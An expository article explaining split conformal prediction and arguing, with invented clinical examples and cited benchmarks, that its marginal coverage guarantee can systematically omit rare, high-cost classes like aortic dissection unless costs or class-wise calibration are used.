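# Why conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is not enough when errors have unequal costs

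## What conformal prediction does and what it promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a guarantee to the output of a machine-learning model. An ordinary classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, gives one answer per case, such as "pneumonia" for a patient. A conformal method gives a list of candidate answers, called the prediction set, which contains the true answer with a frequency the user picks beforehand, such as 90% or 95%. The guarantee needs very few assumptions and holds even for a bad model. But it limits only how often the set leaves out the true answer. When some mistakes are far worse than others, as in medicine or fraud detection, the people relying on the set also need to know which true answers it tends to leave out and what happens when it does.

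Conformal prediction dates from the late 1990s. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) modified the support-vector machine, a kind of classifier, to give a measure of the evidence for each prediction as well as the prediction itself. Early versions needed a lot of computation because they refitted the model for every new case. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced a faster variant, now called split conformal prediction, which trains the model once. Most people use this version today.

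For a long time, conformal prediction was little used in medicine. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, searched the literature and found 14 papers, most of them written without input from practising clinicians. Doctors already work with a differential diagnosis, though, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and a prediction set looks a lot like one. Jessica, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post on a statistics blog, gives this resemblance as one reason for the interest in medical uses, and doctors' routine need to rule critical conditions in or out as another. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, motivate their method with a patient whose likeliest diagnosis is a stomach ache but whose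 doctor still has to rule out stomach cancer. Those two diagnoses differ mostly in how much harm a mistake would do. The method is also practical, because it works on top of any trained model, without retraining, and makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

### The algorithm

Split conformal prediction runs as follows.

1. Train a model on one part of the labelled data. For any case x it must output an estimated probability p(y | x) for each label y. The estimates need not be accurate.
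2. Take n further labelled cases that the model never saw in training, the calibration set. For each one, compute a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly the case's true label fits it according to the model. The simplest score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
3. Choose the miscoverage level α, the share of cases in which the set may omit the truth. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this threshold q.
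4. For a new case, compute the score of every candidate label, and put into the prediction set every label whose score is at most q.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to sort breathless patients into four diagnoses. The hospital knows the true diagnoses of 19 calibration patients, whose sorted scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.35, 0.40, 0.46, 0.52, 0.58, 0.65, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.93. The model had given the true diagnosis a probability of 97% for the patient with the score of 0.03 and 7% for the patient with the score of 0.93.

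The hospital wants 90% coverage, so α is 0.10. Since (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18, q is the 18th smallest score, 0.80. The set includes a label if one minus its probability is at most 0.80, meaning its probability is at least 20%.

For a new patient, the model gives pneumonia 62%, bronchitis 27%, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) 8% and heart failure 3%. The scores are 0.38, 0.73, 0.92 and 0.97, and the prediction set is {pneumonia, bronchitis}. A clearer case, with pneumonia at 95%, would get a set with one label. If the hospital had wanted 95% coverage, q would have been the 19th smallest score, 0.93, and the set would have included embolism too. At 96%, q would have to be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so by convention q is infinite and every patient gets all four labels.

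*What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, a blog post by jjcherian, presents split conformal prediction as a variation on a routine practice in machine learning, which is to estimate a model's average error on held-out data. Split conformal prediction instead uses held-out data to estimate a quantile of the error, the level that 90% of errors stay below. It then reports every answer that would keep the error under that level.

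### The guarantee and why it holds

Write X for the new case, Y for its true label and C(X) for the prediction set. The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The coverage guarantee rests on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption, and so do some draws that aren't independent.

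*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the proof in about a page. In the example, the new patient's true diagnosis has one of the four scores, but we don't yet know which. By the inclusion rule, the set contains the true diagnosis exactly when this score is at most q, the 18th smallest calibration score. Suppose we rank the unknown score together with the 19 calibration scores, from smallest to largest. Under exchangeability, nothing distinguishes the new patient from the other 19, so (leaving ties aside) the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It is at most q if it takes one of the first 18, which has probability 18/20, or 90%.

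For general n, the same count gives ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1). This is at least 1 − α and, because rounding up adds less than one, less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The count uses n + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the n calibration cases.

The coverage guarantee does not require an accurate model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would contain random labels and be just large enough to include the true label at the promised rate. A bad model makes the sets larger but does not lower their coverage.

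The coverage guarantee assumes exchangeability, which often fails when a model moves to a new clinical site. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, a study of eye-disease grading, tested its method on a second dataset with different image acquisition and a different mix of grades. The guarantee did not automatically carry over to that dataset, so the study measured coverage there directly.

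The other qualification is that the probability in the guarantee averages over the draw of the calibration set as well as over the new patient. A hospital usually calibrates once and keeps using the result. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested the effect on images of colon tissue, with a target of 90%. When they calibrated on only 10 images, 19% of the calibration sets gave a true coverage below 85%. With 200 images, the shortfall was gone. The coverage a calibration set gives follows an exact distribution, Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For the 19 invented patients that is Beta(18, 2), so the chance of coverage below 85% is about one in five. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

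### Three common scores

The proof holds for any score that users fix before calibrating, so they are free to choose the score. Three scores are common in classification.

There is a strong argument for the score in the example, one minus the label's probability. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that if the probabilities are the true ones, including every label above a fixed probability gives the smallest sets, on average, of any rule with the same overall coverage. The drawback is that the same cutoff applies to every case, so easy cases get more coverage than they need and hard ones get less. The rule can also return an empty set if no label reaches the cutoff.

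Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, addressed the uneven treatment of easy and hard cases with a score now known as APS, for adaptive prediction sets. Rank the labels from most to least probable, and add up the probabilities from the top down to and including the label in question. For the new patient above, pneumonia scores 0.62, bronchitis 0.62 + 0.27 = 0.89, embolism 0.97 and heart failure 1.00. The motivation is an imaginary oracle that knows the true probabilities. Such an oracle would go down the ranking until it had gathered 90% of the probability, and then stop. Real models are miscalibrated, so the calibration step finds the stopping point that actually delivers 90%, which might turn out to be 93% of the model's estimated probability. (Romano and colleagues also randomise whether the last label gets in, so that coverage does not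 overshoot. The arithmetic here leaves that out.)

APS can produce very large sets when there are many labels. The estimated probabilities far down the ranking are mostly noise, so the sets include many low-ranked labels in more or less random order. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore added a penalty that makes these labels harder to include, and called the method regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS). A label's RAPS score is its APS score plus λ × max(0, rank − k), where the user picks λ and k. With k = 2 and λ = 0.1, the score of the embolism, third in the ranking, rises from 0.97 to 1.07, and that of heart failure from 1.00 to 1.20. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a 90% target and one widely used network, the average set shrank from 19 labels under APS to 2 under RAPS.

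All three scores depend on the model's probabilities, and APS and RAPS also depend on how those probabilities rank the labels. Two diagnoses with the same probability and rank get the same score, regardless of how each would affect the patient.

### Coverage for whom

The guarantee above concerns marginal coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, averaged over all cases and classes. This average can hide low coverage in some groups. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, with sets that always contain the true label for A and never for B. Marginal coverage is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee.

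Class-conditional coverage is the same probability among cases that truly belong to one class:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every label y.

For the hospital, this would mean that at least 90% of patients who have an embolism get a set that includes embolism. The standard algorithm, which uses one threshold for everyone, does not guarantee this, and coverage for a rare class can fall close to zero. Calibrating each class separately can guarantee it, but requires more data and produces larger sets.

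Individual coverage requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every possible patient x. Patients and doctors would surely like this guarantee, and many readers think "90% coverage" means this. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Individual coverage would exclude that, but no useful method can guarantee it without further assumptions. When features vary continuously, the data contain no earlier patient exactly like the new one, and outcomes could behave differently at that exact point. A method that guaranteed coverage there anyway would have to allow for every possible outcome, which in classification means returning every label.

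Requiring coverage only within larger subgroups, rather than for each individual, helps little. Barber and colleagues considered 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. They showed that a method meeting this standard does essentially no better than one that aims for 99.5% marginal coverage, which requires very wide predictions. Statisticians know these limits well, but they are less familiar outside the field. Jessica cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that presents conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty", although its coverage guarantee does not hold for each individual.

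Individual coverage would not guarantee class-conditional coverage, either. Suppose every patient has a 3% chance of an embolism, given the available features. A set that lists every diagnosis except embolism then has 97% coverage for each patient, but 0% coverage among patients who have an embolism.

### The cost matrix

To say that one omission is worse than another, one needs a way of writing down how much worse. Decision theorists use a cost matrix, a table with a loss for each pair of action taken and true label. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, work with the smallest version, which has two labels and two decisions. Correct decisions cost nothing, a false negative (missing a real case) costs C_FN, and a false positive (a false alarm) costs C_FP. For the breathless patient it might look like this, again with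 invented numbers:

| | Embolism | No embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Treat for embolism | 0 | 1 |
| Do not treat | 100 | 0 |

We could measure the harm of each error in money or expected days of life lost. The decision depends on the ratio of the two harms, and here the hospital considers one missed embolism as bad as 100 needless treatments. People will disagree about the right ratio, but hardly anyone would set it at one to one in medicine.

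Split conformal prediction uses none of these numbers, only a model, a score, some labelled cases and α. If the cost of a missed embolism rises from 100 to 10,000 and α stays the same, the threshold stays at 0.80 and the patient's set is still {pneumonia, bronchitis}. The theorem doesn't account for costs either. Its proof relies on the rank order of the scores, and an omitted embolism counts as one miss, just as an omitted bronchitis does. The hospital can lower α, but α applies to all the diagnoses at once. Angelopoulos and Bates acknowledge this in their tutorial and point the reader to a broader family of methods, called risk control, for problems where "different mistakes cost different amounts".

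## How a prediction set leaves out an unlikely but lethal class

For a hypothetical patient with chest pain, a model gives muscle strain a probability of 0.62, acid reflux 0.25, angina (pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) 0.10 and aortic dissection 0.03. An aortic dissection is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and it often kills without treatment. If these probabilities are correct, 30 out of 1,000 patients who look the same to the model have a dissection.

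A hospital that wants 95% coverage can build this patient's set by cumulative probability, as in APS, adding diagnoses from most to least likely until the total reaches 95%. Muscle strain gives 62%, reflux brings the total to 87%, and angina brings it to 97%, so the set stops there and leaves out dissection. The hospital could instead include every diagnosis whose probability meets a fixed cutoff. If calibration has set the cutoff at 0.08 (a threshold of 0.92 on the score of one minus the probability), the set contains the same three diagnoses and again omits dissection.

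The guarantee holds here. With the current information, all 1,000 patients get the same set, and it contains the true diagnosis for 970 of them, which is more than the hospital asked for. But the other 30 all have the deadliest of the four conditions. More training data wouldn't help, because the model's probabilities are already right. New information about the patients might help, such as whether the pain feels like tearing or whether blood pressure differs between the two arms, because it would split the 1,000 into groups at higher and lower risk.

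A 3% chance of dissection is realistic for a patient whose doctor is worried enough to order a scan. Thokala, Goodacre and colleagues (2024), in *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome*, drew on a study of emergency departments in which 2.95% of the patients sent for a CT scan of the aorta had acute aortic syndrome, the group of conditions that includes dissection. Among everyone with possible symptoms, the share was 0.26%. For type A cases, which need surgery, Thokala and colleagues put two-month survival at 80% if doctors diagnose the condition promptly and 50% if they miss it at first.

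### Why the smallest set omits dissection

For a given overall coverage, the fixed cut gives the smallest sets on average because it leaves out classes with low estimated probability, and dissection is one of them.

Think of every pairing of a patient with a diagnosis as a possible entry on a list. Each entry adds one to the total length. What it adds to coverage is p(y | x), the probability that this patient has this diagnosis. To reach the required coverage with the fewest entries, the hospital should take the most probable entries first, across all its patients, and stop once it has enough. If q is the probability of the last entry it takes, the rule is to list y when

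p(y | x) ≥ q.

Suppose a hospital broke this rule by listing a 3% diagnosis for one patient and leaving out a 10% diagnosis for another. Swapping the two would raise coverage without changing the average list length, and the hospital could then drop entries elsewhere without falling below its original coverage. Sadinle and colleagues base their proof on the general form of this argument, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic theorem about statistical tests. It shows that the best selection takes candidates in order of how much each contributes per unit of what it uses up.

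Including dissection in the prediction set adds three percentage points of coverage for the patient with chest pain, while including angina adds ten. The cumulative-mass rule works within one patient rather than across all of them, but it also takes the most probable labels first, because it picks the fewest labels that reach the target. Neither calculation accounts for how dangerous a condition is.

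RAPS penalizes low-ranked labels, which makes dissection even harder to include. Under APS, angina scores 0.97 and dissection 1.00. With a penalty of 0.1 for each rank after the second, they score 1.07 and 1.20, so the range of thresholds that includes angina but excludes dissection is more than four times as wide.

### Putting a price on the omission

Suppose the hospital prices its omissions instead. Leaving out the true label y costs c_y. Listing any label costs λ, which stands for the doctor's time and the distraction of a longer list. The expected cost of a set C for patient x is then

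λ × (number of labels in C) + the sum of c_y p(y | x) over the labels not in C.

Each label contributes to this total separately: λ if the hospital lists it and c_y p(y | x) if it doesn't. So the cheapest set includes y when

c_y p(y | x) ≥ λ, or equivalently p(y | x) ≥ λ / c_y.

This rule has the same form as the size-minimal rule, except that each diagnosis has its own cutoff. If every omission costs the same amount c, the two rules coincide, with q = λ / c. A hospital that applies one cutoff to every diagnosis is therefore choosing as though all omissions were equally bad. With q at 0.08, it treats omitting a diagnosis as 12.5 times as costly as adding one more entry, whether the diagnosis is muscle strain or dissection.

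With invented costs, counted in units of one extra entry (λ = 1), the patient's four diagnoses come out like this:

| Diagnosis | Probability | Cost if omitted and true | Expected cost of omitting | Fixed cut at 0.08 | Cheapest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 0.62 | 3 | 1.86 | listed | listed |
| Reflux | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | listed | omitted |
| Angina | 0.10 | 50 | 5.00 | listed | listed |
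| Aortic dissection | 0.03 | 1,000 | 30.00 | omitted | listed |

Both sets have three entries, but the expected cost is 33 for the first (three entries plus 30 for the missing dissection) and 3.75 for the second. However, the second set contains the true diagnosis only 75% of the time, because it leaves out reflux. A hospital that also wants 95% coverage for this patient has to list all four diagnoses, for an expected cost of 4.00. That set has one more entry than the standard set and about an eighth of its expected cost.

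A penalty for listing labels does not help keep a lethal diagnosis in the set unless there is also a penalty for leaving it out. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño et al., 2024) keeps the coverage guarantee and lets the listing penalty vary by label. When penalties add up across labels, its rule lists y if p(y | x) / ℓ(y) is at least some threshold, where ℓ(y) is the penalty for listing y. The size-minimal rule is the case in which all the penalties are equal. (The paper also proposes a score that adds a running total of listing penalties to the APS score. With equal penalties, this total becomes a penalty on rank, much like the one in RAPS.) In the paper's motivating example, the penalty reflects the expense and discomfort of the tests a diagnosis calls for, which are sensible things to limit. Applied to chest pain, however, this penalty could make dissection even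 harder to list, since a CT scan is more of a burden than a few days of antacids.

Assigning a separate penalty to each label is a simplification. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) show in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that, for someone who wants protection against bad outcomes, the best prediction sets need not come from applying a threshold to any score. But this simplification is enough to show where the standard rule's sets differ from those chosen by weighing the penalties.

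### How likely a dissection has to be before a scan is worth it

The losses in the table come mostly from what doctors do or fail to do next. Suppose a missed dissection has a loss of 1,000, a needless scan has a loss of 1, and correct decisions have none. The expected loss is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 if the doctor sends the patient home, and 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 if the doctor orders the scan.

In general, with a probability p of the condition, ignoring it costs p × C_FN on average and acting on it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, and solving for p gives the action threshold:

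p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Singh and colleagues give the same threshold in their work on conformal prediction with unequal costs. Here it is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The patient's probability of dissection is 0.03, about thirty times higher, so a scan is justified even though that probability is too low for the prediction set to include dissection.

(The action threshold is almost the same as the cut for listing, λ / c_y, if a list entry costs as much as a scan. They differ slightly because the hospital pays for an entry whether or not it turns out to be right, while a scan counts as needless only if there is no dissection.)

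The ratio of 1,000 to 1 is invented, but the decision to scan doesn't depend on its exact value. At a probability of 3%, sending the patient home is the better choice only if a missed dissection is less than about 32 times as bad as a needless scan, and few people would put the ratio that low. Figures from Thokala and colleagues suggest that on health alone it is well above 1,000. In their model, scanning everyone in the group with a prevalence of 2.95%, compared with no testing, gains about two years of life in good health per case of acute aortic syndrome. The harm per scan, from cancers that the radiation might cause, is less than a thousandth of a year. Money and the hospital's limited number of scanners also affect the ratio, but neither makes a missed dissection less harmful.

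A more serious weakness of the action threshold is that it needs good probabilities, whereas the coverage guarantee does not. If the true probability is 0.05% rather than the model's 3%, the scan isn't worth doing at these costs. Someone could reasonably prefer conformal prediction for this reason. But in this example, the set omits dissection even though the probabilities are assumed to be correct, so the guarantee's robustness to bad models doesn't help the patient.

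### The thresholds doctors already use

Doctors have used this kind of threshold for half a century. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer first described it in 1975 as the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests available should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing B with C_FN and H with C_FP gives the action threshold above.

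No single probability cutoff suits every disease, because the threshold for treatment varies a lot between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it isn't very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease when a test is available. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat. Both thresholds depend on the accuracy and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of treatment. For the patient with chest pain, the lower threshold matters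 most, because it determines how unlikely a condition must be before doctors can stop looking for it.

Researchers have calculated this testing threshold for several dangerous conditions. In *Prospective multicenter evaluation of PERC*, a study of a checklist for ruling out pulmonary embolism, Kline puts the threshold at about 2% and adds that the risk remaining after a work-up should be below 1%. The trial protocol *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* gives 1.8% and explains that testing below this level does harm because a positive blood test would lead to a CT scan whose risks outweigh its benefits in someone so unlikely to have an embolism. A separate decision analysis, *Testing low risk patients for suspected pulmonary embolism*, arrives at 1.4% from somewhat different assumptions but warns that there is little good data on the numbers that determine the result.

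For heart attacks, the 2018 clinical policy of the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) cites an acceptable miss rate of about 2%. Many doctors want a stricter limit. In a survey the policy also cites, 82% of 1,029 emergency physicians would accept missing at most 1% of major cardiac events. ACEP's committee thought 2% more realistic, according to ACEP Now's *How to manage suspected non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome* (2018). For *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022) asked 126 people at an emergency medicine conference what risk of such an event they would accept when sending a patient home. Half chose 0.01% to 0.1%, and only 31% were comfortable with 1% to 2%. The sample was small and self-selected, and fear of lawsuits may have influenced the answers, as Samuels and colleagues note.

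For dissection itself, Taylor and Iyer (2013), in *A decision analysis to determine a testing threshold for computed tomographic angiography*, found that a scan is better than no testing once the probability exceeds 0.03%, and that a D-dimer test, a cheap blood test, is better from 0.013%. About 0.05% of people with suggestive symptoms have a dissection, so applying the 0.03% threshold literally would mean scanning nearly all of them. Taylor and Iyer instead advise against scanning patients who have no high-risk features, and suggest considering a scan above a probability of 0.3% to 2.1%, depending on age. The patient's 3% is above that whole range.

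The size-minimal rule drops a diagnosis when its probability is below q, which is 8% in the example. The published thresholds are much lower, from 2% down to a few hundredths of a percent. The value of q came from α and the calibration scores, not from anyone at the hospital deciding that an 8% chance of a dissection was safe to leave off the list. Different patients in the calibration set would have given a different q.

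The published thresholds are imprecise. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that clinicians have made little use of the original model because its thresholds often look implausible compared with what doctors actually do. The model also didn't explicitly account for patients' values. In their revised version, doubling the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment doubles the threshold. So people could reasonably disagree about whether the right threshold for a given patient is 0.1% or 2%, but 8% would be hard to justify.

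### Which remote possibilities belong on the list

One objection is that chest pain has dozens of possible causes, so a list that names them all is useless. A short list has to leave out unlikely causes, such as dissection.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prediction set can help by focusing a doctor's attention on a few possibilities, when the ones that come to mind might otherwise depend on which cases the doctor has seen recently. But if a set helps by directing attention, what it leaves out matters more. Doctors already miss aortic dissections when a more common diagnosis seems to fit. In a Swedish study, *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, emergency departments initially missed 16 of 98 cases, and the misses were associated with an initial suspicion of a heart attack. The study did not involve prediction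 sets, so this evidence is only indirect, but a set of three diagnoses more common than dissection could plausibly have a similar effect.

It also doesn't follow that the list should leave out dissection in particular. For a second patient, the model might give a 3% chance of dissection and a 3% chance of shingles, which can cause chest pain for some days before the rash appears. Including either one adds one line to the list and three percentage points of coverage. But a doctor who misses the shingles will usually find out when the rash comes, and the patient will have lost a few days. If that delay has a cost of 5 on the earlier scale, the expected cost of leaving shingles out is 0.15, which is less than the cost of an entry, so the list should leave it out. The expected cost of leaving out dissection is 30. Hullman and colleagues similarly point out that a doctor may do better to follow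 up a possible melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, even when psoriasis is the more likely diagnosis.

A set chosen to minimize expected cost still leaves out most remote possibilities, because they are too rare, too mild or both. For example, a condition that costs 1,000 to miss but has a probability of one in 100,000 contributes an expected cost of only 0.01, so the set with the lowest expected cost omits it. Lowering α until the shared cutoff fell to 3% would also put dissection on the list, but the list would then include every harmless diagnosis with a probability of 3% or more, for every patient.

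The remaining part of the objection is about over-testing. If the list includes dissection, anxious doctors may scan everyone, and Samuels and colleagues warn that very low tolerance for missed cases leads to unnecessary admissions, infections and false alarms. But a doctor who considers dissection doesn't have to order a scan immediately. Thokala and colleagues found that in the group with a prevalence of 2.95%, scanning everyone was not cost-effective, but it was cost-effective to choose whom to scan using a bedside risk score and a D-dimer test costing about £7. This would also roughly halve the number of scans.

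## Why one shared threshold can leave a rare class uncovered

A set that leaves out one patient's dissection could be bad luck. But even over thousands of patients, 95% coverage overall doesn't guarantee that the sets will include about 95% of the dissections. Researchers who have measured coverage of rare classes often find that it is far below the overall rate.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a lethal condition and α is 5%. The prediction sets may then omit the true diagnosis for 500 patients. If these misses were spread evenly, they would include about 5 of the 100 lethal cases. But the sets could omit the lethal condition for all 100 patients who have it and still stay within the limit, as long as they missed no more than 400 of the other patients.

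The hospital would struggle to notice this from its overall coverage. If the sets went from covering every lethal case to covering none, and nothing else changed, overall coverage would fall by one percentage point.

### How common cases fix the threshold

Standard conformal prediction uses pooled calibration, which computes one threshold from the calibration cases of all classes together. Suppose the hospital calibrates on 1,000 patients, 10 with the lethal condition and 990 with more common ones. With α at 5%, the threshold q is the 951st smallest of the 1,000 scores. Among the common cases alone, q is the 941st smallest score if the 10 lethal cases have the lowest scores of all, and the 951st if they have the highest. So the common cases determine q to within ten places in their own ranking, however well or badly the model recognises the lethal condition.

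Calibration therefore barely corrects for a model that is bad at the lethal class. If a third of the patients had pneumonia and the model got worse at recognising it, many calibration scores would rise, q would rise with them, and the sets would grow until overall coverage recovered. If the model stopped recognising the lethal condition, q would move up at most ten places in the ranking of calibration scores, and the sets would omit the condition more often.

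Rare classes also tend to have high scores. The model has fewer examples to learn from, and even correct probabilities are low for a rare condition that looks like a common one, such as dissection, which can look like muscle strain. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) reports the same pattern in photographs of plants and animals. The classifier consistently gave rare species probabilities near zero, so their scores clustered near 1.

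### The lowest coverage a class can have

Let π be the prevalence of a class, meaning its share of all cases. Let c be the coverage among cases of that class and d the coverage among all other cases. Overall coverage is the average of the two, weighted by how common they are:

overall coverage = πc + (1 − π)d.

For a given overall coverage, c is lowest when d is 1, because then every miss falls on the class. Since the guarantee puts overall coverage at 1 − α or more,

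1 − α ≤ πc + (1 − π)d ≤ πc + (1 − π).

Rearranging gives c ≥ 1 − α/π. Coverage can't be negative, so the full statement is

c ≥ max(0, 1 − α/π).

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this floor while studying how hospitals might use prediction sets to decide which patients can go without human review. α/π is the number of misses allowed divided by the number of cases in the class, so the floor is easy to work out by counting.

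| Prevalence (π) | α | Cases of the class in 10,000 | Misses allowed in 10,000 | Lowest possible coverage of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.500 |
| 0.228 | 0.10 | 2,280 | 1,000 | 0.561 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 10 | 0.900 |

Even a class that makes up half of all cases might get only 90% coverage when the hospital asked for 95%.

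Overall coverage alone cannot guarantee more than this floor, because some predictors cover the lethal condition at exactly that rate. When π is at most α, a predictor can give every patient the full list of diagnoses except the lethal one. Its sets contain the truth for everyone without the lethal condition, so its overall coverage is 1 − π, which is at least 1 − α. The predictor is therefore valid, even though it never lists the lethal condition. When π is larger than α, a predictor can list every other diagnosis for everyone and omit the lethal one for a fraction α/π of the patients who have it. Its overall coverage is then exactly 1 − α, and its coverage of the lethal condition is exactly 1 − α/π.

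Nobody would build these predictors on purpose, but Li and colleagues' data suggest that poor coverage of a rare class also occurs in practice. They used a model to predict, from clinical information, whether each of 123 lung-cancer patients would die within two years; 28 (22.8%) did. With a target of 90%, overall coverage was 91.0%, but coverage among the patients who died was 61.0%.

With overall coverage of 91.0% and 22.8% of patients dying, coverage for the patients who died could not have been lower than 60.5%. The measured result was close to that minimum, because the sets contained the true outcome for nearly every survivor and nearly all the misses were patients who died.

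Li and colleagues had adjusted the probabilities of the model behind these sets to match the lower death rate in this group of patients. Without that adjustment, the same procedure had an overall coverage of 91.7% and included death for every patient who died, but every patient still needed review. The two systems therefore had almost the same overall coverage but differed by 39 percentage points in their coverage of patients who died. These figures are averages over 200 random splits of one small group, with about seven deaths in each calibration set, so another hospital shouldn't expect the same numbers.

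### Lowering α

The obvious reply is that the hospital should ask for more coverage. If 95% allows too many misses, it could set α lower.

This does work in principle. The miss rate within a class can be as high as α/π, so to guarantee that it is at most ε, the hospital needs

α ≤ επ.

If a condition has a prevalence of 1% and we can tolerate missing 1% of its cases, α has to be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. This means 99.99% coverage, or one miss per 10,000 patients. A condition ten times rarer would need 99.999% coverage at the same miss rate.

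Such a low α requires a lot of data. The threshold is finite only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which here means 9,999 calibration cases. With fewer, every patient gets every diagnosis. With exactly 9,999, q is the largest score in the calibration set, so a single strange or mislabelled patient sets the threshold for everyone. (About 100 of those 9,999 patients would have the lethal condition, and 99 are enough to give that condition its own threshold at the same 1% miss rate.)

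The sets also get much larger. At α = 0.01%, they include any diagnosis that fits the patient at least as well as the worst-fitting true diagnosis among thousands of calibration patients. In *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2026), lowering α from 10% to 5% raised the average APS set from about 36 labels to 67 on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 labels, some much rarer than others. Reaching 0.01% would mean halving α about nine more times.

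The floor is a worst case, and a decent model may not need an α anywhere near 0.0001. The hospital could lower α step by step until its sets included enough of the lethal cases in a held-out sample, and it might be able to stop at 1% or 2%. But its confidence about the lethal condition would then come from that sample, not from the coverage guarantee. It would also still be lengthening the list for every other diagnosis to improve coverage of one.

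Ding and colleagues compared lowering α in the standard method with using methods that aim directly at coverage of rare classes, for instance by taking into account how common each class is. Lowering α did improve coverage of the rare classes, but the direct methods consistently improved it more for the same average set size. Li and colleagues tried values of α from 1% to 30% on the lung-cancer patients and found that the hospital could clear fewer patients who go on to die only by sending more patients to human review.

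### Fifteen datasets with a rare class

The most extensive measurements come from the July 2026 benchmark by Singh and colleagues, which uses 15 public tabular datasets, each with two labels, one rarer than the other. The rare labels include credit-card fraud, malignant breast lesions, and failures of a truck's air-pressure system. Their prevalence ranges from 0.17% for fraud to 30% for bad loans.

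On each dataset they trained seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to ensembles of decision trees. They used each model's probabilities in three forms: uncorrected, and with each of two standard corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. They repeated everything with 10 random seeds, for a total of 3,150 runs. The target was always 90% coverage.

| Method | Coverage of the rare class | Average set size | Cases sent to review | Mean cost per case |
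|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, one minus probability | 30.5% | 1.04 | 12.5% | 0.413 |
| Pooled, APS | 55.6% | 1.09 | 19.8% | 0.380 |
| Pooled, RAPS | 48.7% | 1.07 | 15.7% | 0.444 |
| Class-wise | 92.2% | 1.36 | 38.3% | 0.143 |
| Class-wise, cost-controlled | 97.7% | 1.71 | 71.9% | 0.021 |
| Cost-tuned cutoff, no sets | 80.0% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.340 |

With pooled calibration and the simplest score, the prediction sets included the rare label in fewer than a third of the cases where it was true. APS and RAPS did better but still missed it in about half of those cases. Class-wise calibration, which gives each label its own threshold, reached the target coverage.

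Coverage was lowest for the truck failures, which make up 1.7% of their dataset. With gradient-boosted models (ensembles of decision trees built one after another), prediction sets with one shared threshold covered 0.8% of the failures. Coverage was 4.0% for dangerous seismic events in mines and 7.6% for defective software modules.

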